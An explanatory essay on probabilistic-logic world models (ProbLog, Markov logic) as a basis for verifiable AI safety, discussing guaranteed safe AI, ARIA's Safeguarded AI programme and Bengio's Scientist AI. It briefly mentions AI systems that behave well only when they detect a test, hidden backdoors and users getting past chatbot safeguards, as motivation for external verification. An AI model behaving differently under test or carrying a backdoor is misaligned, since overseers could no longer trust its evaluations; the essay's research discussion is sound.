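# Explicit probabilistic-logic world models as a basis for safe AI: can they scale?

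## What a probabilistic-logic world model is and how it would check an AI

A probabilistic-logic world model describes some part of the world using logical rules with probabilities attached. A computer can use it to calculate how likely an event is and how much a given action would change that likelihood. People can read and edit the rules, unlike the knowledge in a neural network, which is stored as millions or billions of numerical weights.

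The languages for writing such models come from statistical relational learning, a field of AI research that combines logic with probability. *Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming*, a survey of one branch of the field, traces that branch to work in the early 1990s by Dantsin, Ng and Subrahmanian, Poole, and Sato. The two best-known languages, Markov logic and ProbLog, followed in 2006 and 2007.

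AI safety researchers became interested more recently. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed that powerful AI systems should have a quantitative safety guarantee based on an explicit model of the world. The proposal does not specify a modelling language, but probabilistic logic is a natural candidate, with about thirty years of results to examine.

In a toy example, two pumps keep a basement dry. In a given week, each pump fails with probability 0.01 and the power fails with probability 0.001. The basement floods if the power fails or both pumps fail. The AI system that manages the building proposes taking one pump out of service for maintenance, and someone has to decide whether to allow it.

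### Why neither logic nor a Bayesian network is enough

First-order logic describes objects and the relations between them. It allows a single rule to cover every pump without naming any of them. Russell (2014), in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, estimates that the rules of chess take about one page in first-order logic. They take about 100,000 pages in propositional logic, where each statement concerns one piece on one square at one move. As a finite automaton, which is a list of states and transitions, they would take 10^38 pages.

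Logic alone doesn't express how likely something is. It can express that pump A or pump B has failed, but as Belle (2023) points out in *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI*, such a disjunction doesn't specify which is likelier. A set of logical rules also excludes any situation that breaks even one of them, and Richardson and Domingos observe in *Markov Logic Networks* that in most domains people struggle to write non-trivial rules that always hold. For example, "a recently serviced pump works" is useful to know but occasionally false. Contradictions are a worse problem, because once two rules conflict, every statement follows from the set, including both "the basement floods" and "the basement stays dry."

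Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, handle degrees of probability well. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Four variables would cover the basement. Bayesian networks are harder to use when there are many similar objects, because each object needs its own variables. Russell illustrates this with Pearl's textbook example of a house alarm that a burglary or an earthquake can set off. If the model includes the neighbours, every house needs its own burglary and alarm variables, with identical tables and identical links to the earthquake, and someone has to add them one at a time. Researchers first dealt with this by writing program loops that generated the networks. That works, but the general knowledge that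 all these alarms behave alike is then in the loop and not in the model. A hospital would have the same problem, because a Bayesian network can connect one patient's drug to that patient's kidney function but cannot express a rule about any patient who takes the drug.

So the two traditions had complementary gaps. In Russell's phrase, "the world is uncertain and it has things in it".

### Possible worlds

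Nearly all languages that combine logic and probability are based on possible worlds. A possible world assigns true or false to every basic fact in a model. The basement example has three basic facts (pump A fails, pump B fails, the power fails), so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds. The rules determine whether the basement floods in each world, so flooding is not a basic fact. If the three failures are independent, the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its three true or false values.

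| Pump A | Pump B | Power | Probability | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | on | 0.9791199 | no |
| fails | works | on | 0.0098901 | no |
| works | fails | on | 0.0098901 | no |
| fails | fails | on | 0.0000999 | yes |
| works | works | off | 0.0009801 | yes |
| fails | works | off | 0.0000099 | yes |
| works | fails | off | 0.0000099 | yes |
| fails | fails | off | 0.0000001 | yes |

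The probability of any statement is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. The basement floods in five worlds, whose probabilities add up to 0.0010999, or about one chance in 909. A shorter calculation gives the same number. The basement stays dry only if the power holds (0.999) and the pumps do not both fail (1 − 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9999), so P(flood) = 1 − 0.999 × 0.9999 = 0.0010999.

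We can also use the table to reason from effects to causes. If the basement has flooded, the probability that the power failed is the weight of the worlds with both a power failure and a flood, divided by the weight of all the worlds with a flood. This is 0.001 / 0.0010999, or about 0.91.

Getting a full table like this from a set of written statements is harder than it looks. The earliest attempts to unite logic and probability attached probabilities directly to sentences. But "At least one pump fails, with probability 0.02" is compatible with two equally poor pumps, and also with one perfect pump and one bad one. Russell explains that each such statement narrows the set of allowed distributions, but that it is not easy to narrow the set to exactly one. In the languages that caught on, anything written within the rules defines a single distribution. They guarantee this in two main ways.

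### Probabilities on facts: Sato's semantics and ProbLog

*A Statistical Learning Method for Logic Programs with Distribution Semantics* (Sato, 1995) puts all the uncertainty into the basic facts and leaves the rules purely logical. It starts with a probability distribution over the facts. Each choice of which facts are true gives an ordinary logic program, which determines the truth of everything else. The distribution over facts therefore extends to exactly one distribution over complete worlds. Several languages share this approach, called the distribution semantics.

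ProbLog is the best known of them. De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen introduced it in *ProbLog* (2007) as a probabilistic version of the logic programming language Prolog. A ProbLog program defines a probability distribution over ordinary logic programs. Each line is included with its stated probability, independently of the others, and the probability of a query is the chance that it succeeds in a program sampled this way.

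The basement takes nine lines:

```
0.001::power_fails.
0.01::fails(P) :- pump(P).
pump(a).
pump(b).
out(P) :- fails(P).
out(P) :- serviced(P).
running :- pump(P), \+ out(P).
flood :- power_fails.
flood :- \+ running.
```

`:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `\+` means "not". So each pump fails with probability 0.01. A pump is out if it fails or if someone is servicing it. The station is running if some pump is not out, and there is a flood if the power fails or the station is not running. None of the rules mentions pump A or pump B by name.

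The probabilistic facts are assumed to be independent of one another, but a program's author can introduce dependence through the rules. If both pumps rely on one fuse, the author adds a fact for the fuse and a rule that a blown fuse puts every pump out. Under the closed-world assumption, anything that the program does not imply is false. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013) explain in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* that the rules for an event together define it, so the event happens if and only if one of them applies. A cause of flooding that nobody wrote down, such as a burst main, therefore adds nothing to the calculated risk.

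The approach can also model change over time. Sato's paper models a machine that breaks down with a probability that depends on its age and is then replaced by a new one. A few lines of code define the probability of every possible history of the machine.

To compute an answer, Fierens and colleagues first ground the program. Grounding means replacing a general rule by one copy for every combination of objects it applies to. With two pumps, each rule containing the variable P turns into two copies. With a hundred pumps it turns into a hundred, and a rule about pairs of pumps turns into ten thousand. Their method keeps only the copies that bear on the question. In their version of the burglar alarm two neighbours, John and Mary, may each call when they hear it. If the question is how likely a burglary is given that John called, Mary drops out of the calculation entirely. (The answer, with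 their numbers, is 0.357.)

The next step turns the ground rules into one logical formula. For the basement, the formula amounts to "there is a flood exactly when the power fails or both pumps are out." Each basic fact and its negation then get weights, such as 0.01 for "pump A fails" and 0.99 for its negation, while statements derived from the rules get weight 1. The weight of a world is the product of the weights in it. Weighted model counting adds up the weights of all the worlds in which a statement is true. For the flood it gives 0.0010999, which matches the table. The translation is useful because many probability questions reduce to this task, for which general-purpose solvers exist. Because the number of worlds doubles with every basic fact, the solvers try to avoid visiting the worlds one by one.

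### Weights on rules: Markov logic

Richardson and Domingos went the other way and attached numbers to the rules. A Markov logic network is a list of first-order formulas, each with a weight. In ordinary logic a world that breaks a rule is impossible. In Markov logic it is only less probable, and how much less depends on the weight of the rule and on how many times the world breaks it:

$$P(\text{world}) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\, n_i(\text{world})\Big)$$

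Here w_i is the weight of rule i, and n_i is the number of its ground copies that are true in the world. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of all worlds sum to one. One of their example rules, "friendless people smoke", has weight 2.3. Other things being equal, each friendless non-smoker makes a world about ten times less probable, since e^2.3 is roughly 10.

Domingos and Lowd (2019), in *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic*, work through the smallest possible case, with one rule and one object. Adapted to a single pump, the rule is "if a pump has had a service, it works", with weight w. Of the four possible worlds, only the one with a serviced pump that does not work breaks the rule. Its probability is 1/(3e^w + 1), and each of the other three has probability e^w/(3e^w + 1). The probability that the pump works, given a service, is therefore 1/(1 + e^−w). This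 is 50% when w is 0 and 99% when w is 4.6, and as w grows without limit, the rule becomes a strict logical rule. Conflicting rules don't make the model inconsistent, because the formula balances their weights against each other.

The basement example can also be written in this format. If the definition of a flood has infinite weight, "this pump fails" has a weight of −4.6 (the logarithm of 0.01/0.99) and "the power fails" has a weight of −6.9, the same eight probabilities result. Fierens and colleagues show that every ProbLog program, once grounded, has an equivalent Markov logic network. An engineer can check the probability 0.01 against the maintenance log, but the weight −4.6 corresponds to that failure rate only if no other weighted rule bears on pump failures. Adding such a rule will generally change the probability that a pump fails, even if the weight stays at −4.6.

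### Checking a proposed action

Dalrymple and colleagues divide the job of answering an AI's request among three components, and the basement example now has a small version of each.

The world model is the nine-line program. Its task is to give the consequences of an action, and how likely each is.

The safety specification is a formal statement of what is acceptable. For the basement, it is that the probability of a flood must not exceed 0.002. A specification can only refer to things that the world model represents. This one could not limit the risk of injury to the technician, because the program does not represent the technician.

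The verifier is the procedure that shows whether a proposed action meets the specification according to the world model. Here, it uses a weighted model counter to compute the probability of a flood, then compares that probability with the limit. With both pumps available, the probability is 0.0010999, which is within the limit. The AI's proposal adds one line to the program, `serviced(a).`, which makes pump A unavailable in every possible world. The basement then stays dry only if the power holds and pump B works, so P(flood) = 1 − 0.999 × 0.99 = 0.01099. The verifier rejects the action because this is more than five times the limit and about ten times the earlier risk.

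If the building had a third pump, the model would need one more fact, `pump(c).`, but no rule changes. Servicing pump A would then leave two pumps running, so the risk would again be 0.0010999 and the same proposal would pass. A Bayesian network would need a new variable and a rebuilt table.

The check never looked inside the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues state that their approach does not depend on how the AI was built, and that the AI may remain uninterpretable. Ideally, they want the verifier to produce a proof certificate along with its answer, which is evidence that a small trusted program can check. In the basement example, a line of arithmetic would be enough.

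Safety engineers have long used this arithmetic in fault trees, diagrams that trace how component failures combine into an accident. Dalrymple and colleagues remark that this kind of analysis "can be interpreted as deduction in probabilistic logic". In their example, which is close to the pumps, two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n. If the failures are independent, both components fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Nearly all the reassurance the second pump gives comes from this squaring, which depends on the failures being independent.

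Researchers have already used ProbLog this way, as a "shield" between an AI and its actions, at least in simulation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car whose neural network estimates a 0.8 probability that there is an obstacle ahead. A written rule gives a 0.9 probability of a crash if the car accelerates towards an obstacle, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield raises or lowers the probability of choosing each action according to how safe that action is compared with the average, so the car accelerates less often. Earlier shields classified actions as safe or unsafe and blocked the unsafe ones, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic when sensors are noisy. They prove that, according to the written model, the adjusted behaviour is never less safe than the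 original.

Nobody disputes the arithmetic. The disagreement is about what happens when the system is a power grid or a hospital instead of a basement, and it involves five questions. The first is whether these languages can express what a serious safety case needs, such as a failure rate that engineers know only to lie somewhere between 0.005 and 0.03. The second is how much computation an answer takes with 2^1000 possible worlds instead of eight. The third is who or what will supply the thousands of rules and numbers, which could come from experts, learning algorithms or, more recently, language models. The fourth is whether people can audit the result, because a model can be readable line by line and still be too much for anyone to check as a whole. The fifth is whether a guarantee about the model also holds in the real world. The figure 0.0010999 was calculated from a nine-line program,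 and it applies to the actual basement only if the pumps fail independently and nothing else can let the water in.

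## The case for explicit, audited world models

The owner of the basement could skip the nine-line program and test the AI by letting it run a few spare buildings for a year and counting the floods. AI developers mostly work this way today. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that such tests can find faults but cannot put a trustworthy limit on the faults they miss, and that safety-critical AI therefore needs an explicit model of the consequences of its actions.

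### What testing leaves open

Their simplest example is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. They infer that the car probably fails less than once per million miles. The evidence for this is weak, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. Reaching 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure. If the acceptable rate is one failure per billion miles, nobody can drive far enough to confirm it. The inference also assumes that driving conditions stay the same, but human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

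More testing doesn't help against an AI that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, because its record will be as clean as a safe AI's. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. And testers miss many flaws that no one hid on purpose. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

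*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a British government research programme, describes an asymmetry in testing a model with a finite set of questions. A bad answer proves that there is a problem, but good answers to every question give little confidence about questions outside the set. Users also embed models in larger programs that call them repeatedly, which multiplies the situations that nobody has tested.

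Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison makes their proposal look somewhat more promising than it should, because bridges obey well-understood mechanics and don't change their behavior when inspected. They recommend keeping testing as part of a portfolio that ranges from quick evaluations to laborious proofs, since nobody knows when the stronger methods will be ready or needed.

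### From outputs to outcomes

A proof about the AI alone would not show that its output is safe either. Any harm from the instruction "Take pump A out of service" would happen later, in the basement. Without a world model, a verifier can check only how the AI's outputs relate to its inputs. Dalrymple notes that this is enough for some useful properties, such as robustness to small malicious changes in the input, but not for any kind of physical safety.

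The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires a world model that covers every potential future effect of the AI that matters to the safety specification. This is demanding, but the model can leave out everything else. A model for limiting floods, for example, can ignore the colour of the pumps.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would give if someone managed to build it.

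| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the AI's design. |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator. |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models. People test whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made. |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited. |
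| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics. |
| 5 | None. The safety specification has to hold in every possible world. |

Level 3 consists of readable causal models that experts have fully checked. The basement program would qualify once an engineer had checked all nine lines. At level 2, people probe the generator but don't read every model it produces, so level 3 is more reassuring mostly because experts have read the whole model. Level 5 suits properties that don't depend on the environment, such as whether a program sorts any list correctly.

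Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-built models, such as those engineers write for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5 on the scale. This seems generous, since an engineer who copies a failure rate from a maintenance log hasn't derived it from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on the state of human cells, which someone has to learn from data.

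One system can combine several levels. A designer might prove strong properties of the sensors and use a much weaker model of the people around them. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterminism, which means listing what a person might do without assigning probabilities. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every item on the list. A model of the technician would include "forgets to switch the pump back on" without estimating how often that happens.

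Instead of modeling the world, researchers could try to make the AI itself readable and prove things about it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this might work, but they expect the world to be easier to describe. The rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, and Euclid's axioms are simpler than a program that proves theorems from them well. In both examples, though, people created the domain by writing down its rules, so a short description was bound to exist, which isn't true of a hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues say that whether the world is generally easier to describe than the AI is an empirical question, which seems right.

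An explicit model would also have political uses. In other safety-critical industries, developers have to state the assumptions behind their risk estimates, and regulators can challenge them. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI. They add that rival companies or countries could check one another's certificates without having to trust one another, much as verification made some nuclear treaties possible. Developers would have to do much of the work only once, because a finished specification and verifier could serve many AI systems, whereas they have to repeat thorough tests for each new system.

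### Russell's "well-founded" AI

In this scheme, the world model is readable but the AI can remain a black box. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the proposal, has also pursued a more radical plan in which the AI itself would be readable. In *Community Perspective*, a 2023 interview with Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation that funds the work, he calls this "well-founded" AI, meaning that people could rigorously understand how the system works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. He hopes to draw effort away from the "gargantuan and completely mysterious systems" of the big technology companies.

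Russell's main tool is probabilistic programming, in which ordinary code with random choices defines a probability distribution. A program for the basement would randomly set whether each pump fails, then compute whether the water rises. The flood risk is the long-run share of runs that end in a flood. Of all the safety proposals, Russell's is the closest to statistical relational learning, and ProbLog is itself a probabilistic programming language. For a less technical account of his approach, Russell refers readers to his article on unifying logic and probability, which gives the page counts for the rules of chess.

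Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell*, a description of the project, argues for building AI this way using the example of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, the instrument that detects ripples in space-time. An AI would have to know physics to invent it, and could not get that knowledge from billions of earlier examples because there weren't any. So a general-purpose AI needs to know things and to reason with what it knows. This is a good argument for general knowledge that an AI can recombine, but a weaker argument that the knowledge has to be in readable code, since a neural network could learn physics from textbooks and hold it in its weights.

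Russell's plan is also harder to carry out than a check on someone else's AI. A checker needs only enough knowledge to answer the safety question, while a well-founded AI has to do the whole job well enough that people choose it over a neural network. The project combines probabilistic programming with formal verification and a theory of how to build agents from components, and its description calls the result an "alternative bet" to deep learning. So far the project has produced research on parts of the problem. Of the five papers that Schmidt Sciences lists, one offers a better method of inference for probabilistic programs and another finds evidence that a chess-playing neural network looks ahead. None presents a general-purpose system of the kind Russell describes.

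### Is the world too complex to model?

Both plans need somebody to describe complicated parts of the world well enough to rely on the description. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the objection that this is impossible, perhaps because the world is chaotic. They reply first that a model can include the chance that it is wrong. Suppose that a proof shows an AI to be safe for n steps according to the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the AI is safe in the real world with probability at least

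$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the error probability ε is 0.001 per step, the guarantee falls to 37% after a thousand steps. An AI that makes one decision an hour makes 8,760 in a year, so 99% confidence over the year requires an ε of about one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI only for a limited period, monitoring it for signs that the model is failing, and keeping a simpler backup controller ready. These measures would help, but someone still has to estimate ε, and the estimate can't come from the model whose errors it describes.

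They also argue that the objection applies to any strategy for making AI safe, because every such strategy depends on beliefs about the real world that could be false. An explicit model at least makes those beliefs visible. This is an advantage over a trained simulator, because an engineer can look at the 0.01 in the basement program and disagree with it.

Still, a model's author can write down only the assumptions they noticed. The basement program assumes that water mains never burst, but no line states this, so a reader would have to notice the omission. Writing assumptions down doesn't reduce their number either. A landlord who keeps the AI away from the pumps also makes assumptions, but far fewer.

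Dalrymple and colleagues go further, arguing that if nobody can build a good enough model to show that an AI meets some specification, then presumably nobody can ensure that it does. This argument is effective against anyone who offers a rival guarantee, but not against people who never expected a guarantee and would settle for reducing the risk.

Proponents of explicit world models argue that if AI can be as dangerous as the worst scenarios suggest, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Those scenarios mostly involve an AI that makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably, which would require it to predict the world well.

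If the world were too chaotic for any useful model, the same chaos would ruin the AI's plans, so I think this objection fails.

It doesn't show that a person could read the model. A capable AI's knowledge of the world may exist only as numerical weights, which would put it at level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that accuracy and readability may conflict where human behaviour is involved.

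Planning is also easier than giving a guarantee. A burglar needs only one way into a building and can try a window if the door is locked, while a guard who promises that nobody will get in has to know about every door and window. Similarly, an AI could succeed by predicting a few steps at a time and correcting its course, but a verifier has to bound everything that might follow.

### Accurate without being exact

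Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, answers the complexity objection by arguing that the model's claims must be true but can be imprecise. For example, a forecast of 10 to 20 degrees is accurate if the temperature turns out to be 14.

Such a model is called a sound over-approximation. It allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps more, so if everything the model allows is safe, everything the real system does is safe too. Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness in terms of single steps. A model is sound if, when it takes one step from the real system's current state, described in the model's terms, the outcomes it allows include everything the real system could have done in that step.

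Suppose the engineers know only that each pump's weekly failure rate lies between 0.005 and 0.03. If the failures are independent, the flood risk with both pumps available is between 0.00102 and 0.00190, always below the limit of 0.002. With one pump out for maintenance, the risk is between 0.006 and 0.031, always above the limit. The verifier can therefore approve the normal arrangement and reject the maintenance even though nobody knows the exact failure rates.

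A range like this is one way to represent Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a single probability, as opposed to Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with definite probabilities. Ammann's argument requires a modelling language that handles both.

A loose model may lead the verifier to reject things that are safe. Suppose the failure rate is again exactly 0.01, but the engineers aren't sure that the pumps fail independently, because one lightning strike might disable both. A sound model then has to allow for the worst case, in which the pumps always fail together. The upper limit on the flood risk rises from 0.0011 to 0.011, and the verifier rejects the basement before the AI has proposed anything. At the extreme, a model that allows every outcome is sound but useless. The range also has to contain the true failure rate, which no proof can guarantee because it depends on the actual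 pumps. So Ammann's argument means that modellers don't need exact knowledge, but they still have to find bounds that are both true and tight.

### ARIA's programme, from gatekeepers to cybersecurity

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body, has been paying researchers to attempt this. It has committed £59m to its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal.

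The original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. As Dalrymple described it, advanced AI models would first help experts write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, along with a safety specification. Teams of people would audit the model, because every later step would depend on it. Other AI models would train a controller for the grid and search for a proof that it met the specification. A simple, formally verified proof-checker would then check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

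Dalrymple's programme would create a general language in which people and AI could develop many kinds of model together. He did not expect people to write all this knowledge by hand, and cited *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton warns against building human ideas about the world into AI systems. The language would unify many existing ones, including ProbLog, differential equations and Bayesian networks. Dalrymple wanted early demonstrations in fields that scientists already understand and where small differences in starting conditions don't make predictions unreliable, such as power grids and supply chains.

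Dalrymple's much larger political goal was to convince scientists that AI with quantitative guarantees could make the world safe from rogue AI in under 15 years and, in the meantime, deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. He argued from game theory that governments and companies would then have good reason to agree to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with such guarantees.

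The work went to plan at first. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine UK teams would work on safety-critical applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). ARIA (2025) invited bids, due by 1 October, for a machine-learning team to work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. The winner was to receive £18m.

ARIA then cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from late November, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. He had also thought he would probably select none of the applicants.

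ARIA changed the applications strand next. According to the *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency dropped its planned second call for cyber-physical projects, in which software controls physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity. Existing projects could run to completion. In one of them, a team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser.

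In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18m to the modelling and proof tools. She writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become "less likely" and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. A gatekeeper protects people only from an AI that somebody has put behind it, and ARIA says AI progress has falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The programme has therefore shifted much of its focus from restraining AI to hardening the systems that an unrestrained AI might attack.

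Software is a sensible place to start. An attacker who can only send data to a computer has to find an input that makes the code do something its designers didn't intend. If a proof rules out all such behaviour, no such input exists. The obstacle has been the amount of work required. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20m call for cybersecurity proposals, puts the effort of verifying seL4, the 9,300-line core of an operating system, at about 27 person-years. It also cites a benchmark on which off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82% of the specifications in one programming language and 27% in another. By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects.

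Much of the 2024 plan survives. Ammann still wants quantitative guarantees, small trusted programs that check proofs from untrusted AI, and people who audit the specifications and assumptions. She also still wants a single foundation for modelling that can represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, an ambition she compares to the relational model behind modern databases. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, an earlier version of the web page, lists 22 projects on the theory, including one on probabilistic logic. ARIA's *Funded projects* says their ultimate goal is to model and "soundly over approximate" a wide range of domains. In May 2026 the programme, due to end in late 2027, had not yet found this common foundation.

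The programme has given up its dedicated machine-learning team and no longer expects the world to agree soon to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers. It has postponed demonstrating a guaranteed AI controller in a power grid or similar system, though Ammann hopes to return to such systems as the tools mature. For scientific models of epidemics or the climate, she suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness, which is a considerably weaker goal because a consistent model can still be wrong.

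ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress, and there is no sign that a modelling effort failed. But the change of direction postpones the hardest test of the original idea. A programming language already defines what a program means, and a proof that the program never leaks a password may not involve any probabilities. ARIA excludes phishing, misconfigured systems and physical side channels from the claim, and still plans to have a red team attack the verified software because the specifications may be incomplete. In June 2026, Ammann wrote in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system, at scale, "remains genuinely hard". Eight successful cybersecurity projects would be strong evidence that AI has made proofs easy to produce, but much weaker evidence that anyone can write an explicit model of a hospital.

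## The case for a learned predictor instead of a written model

A hospital may be too complicated for anyone to describe in rules, but a neural network could learn about it from records, textbooks and measurements. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to make AI safe with such a network, called Scientist AI, which he is developing at the nonprofit LawZero. The system would estimate the probability that a statement is true, such as "this action will cause a flood", and would have no goals of its own. Another AI could then act only when the estimated risk of harm was low enough.

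Bengio also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal. Both designs put a check between a powerful AI and the world and express uncertainty as probabilities, but they differ in how much of the system a person must be able to read.

### What a person has to be able to read

Dalrymple and colleagues put Bengio's approach at level 2 on their scale of world models, or at level 4 if the model passes additional checks. At level 3, people would audit the whole model. With Scientist AI, they would read only the explanation that comes with an answer and the ordinary program code that decides what to do with the answer. They could not read the network that assigns the probabilities. *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes the readable part as "interpretable fragments of a world model".

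An engineer could therefore dispute a sentence in an explanation but could not look up every assumption behind the estimate. The definition of guaranteed safe AI is broad enough to include this approach because it allows an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm, provided that the estimate converges as computing power grows.

### Theories and an inference machine

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with two neural networks. One, the world model, generates theories about what caused the observed data. The other, the inference machine, takes a question X and a possible answer Y and estimates the probability of Y given X.

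Each theory T has a weight that depends on how well it predicts the data D and on how short it is. Every extra bit of length halves a theory's prior probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable before anyone looks at the data. The ideal answer averages the predictions of all the theories by weight:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid X, D)\, P(Y \mid X, T)$$

Suppose two theories describe how the basement's pumps fail. If the pumps fail independently, the flood risk is 0.0011, and if they always fail together, it is 0.011. When the data support both theories equally, the average risk is 0.006, three times the limit of 0.002. Averaging is safer than ordinary training, which might settle on independence and give 0.0011 without indicating any uncertainty. But it is less cautious than a sound over-approximation. If independence has a weight of 95%, the average falls to 0.0016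 and the basement meets the limit, while a verifier that uses the worst case of 0.011 would still reject it.

Bengio and colleagues separate the two networks because they expect theories to be much simpler than the skill of answering questions with them, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a good strategy. AlphaGo surpassed human players at Go by training on games generated from the rules. The world model could similarly generate unlimited practice examples for the inference machine, whose accuracy would then depend on computing power instead of the supply of real data. The comparison is somewhat generous, since AlphaGo's designers already had the correct rules. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such methods have generally done worse when the system must also learn the model. Errors in the theories will carry over into the practice examples.

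### Amortised inference

The inference machine is an approximation because exact answers take too much computation. It is fairly easy to say how likely wet grass is if it has rained. But working out how likely rain is if the grass is wet requires adding up the probabilities of all the other explanations, such as snow and sprinklers, and a realistic model has far too many of them.

Amortised inference does most of this work in advance. A network trains on a huge number of examples until it can estimate answers directly. Training takes a lot of computation, but the same network can then be used for many questions, each needing only a quick pass through it.

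The drawback is that a network's error is hard to bound. A weighted model counter that finishes its calculation gives the exact answer for its model, while a network gives an approximation with no proof of how close it is. Suppose a network trains on simulated weeks in the basement, nearly all with both pumps in service. Power failures cause 91% of the floods, so a network that learned only about power failures would estimate the weekly risk at 0.001 instead of 0.0011. That error is small, but the network would also estimate 0.001 for a week in which pump A is out for maintenance, when the correct figure is 0.011, and the AI would get permission to go ahead. This mistake would barely raise the network's average error, because maintenance is rare in the training examples.

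Bengio and colleagues discuss two ways the approximation can fail. The network may find a good theory but get its details slightly wrong. Existing techniques can estimate this error, and a stricter safety threshold can allow for it. The network may also miss a good theory altogether. They compare the search for theories to that of a visually impaired person looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, who can never be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. They suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed. This would help, but a hospital's most dangerous failure might be one that nobody has written about.

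With more computing power, the estimates should converge on the exact probabilities. This is an advantage, but we can't use it to calculate the error of any particular network. As of the 2025 plan, researchers had tried these methods only on specialised theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading AI models to handle.

### Facts, claims and a predictor with no stake

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) revises the design, starting with the training data. Language models learn to imitate human text, which includes lies, flattery and schemes. The new design would first sort all the data into facts and records of who said what and when. Direct measurements, the results of running code and proven statements count as facts, and nearly everything else becomes a record.

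Suppose a pump manufacturer claims in a brochure that its pumps fail once in 100 weeks. The dataset would record only that the manufacturer wrote this. Whether the claim is true becomes a hidden variable, and a network called the Predictor estimates the probability that it is true from everything the claim would help to explain, such as repair logs and customer complaints. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, whereas the Predictor would learn more about the people who write it.

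When someone asks a question, the Predictor can answer immediately, or a second network, the Explainer, can suggest statements that are relevant to the answer. If the question involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include the statement that the claim is true. The Predictor estimates how likely the suggested statements are and averages over the possibilities. These statements also serve as the readable explanation.

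Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the probability of a specified harm if it answers and if it doesn't. It withholds the answer if answering would raise the log-odds of harm too much. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

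A threshold on log-odds limits the relative increase in risk. Servicing pump A raises the log-odds of a flood by 2.3, which is the same increase as when a risk goes from one in a billion to one in 100 million. The designers would need a separate limit on the total risk.

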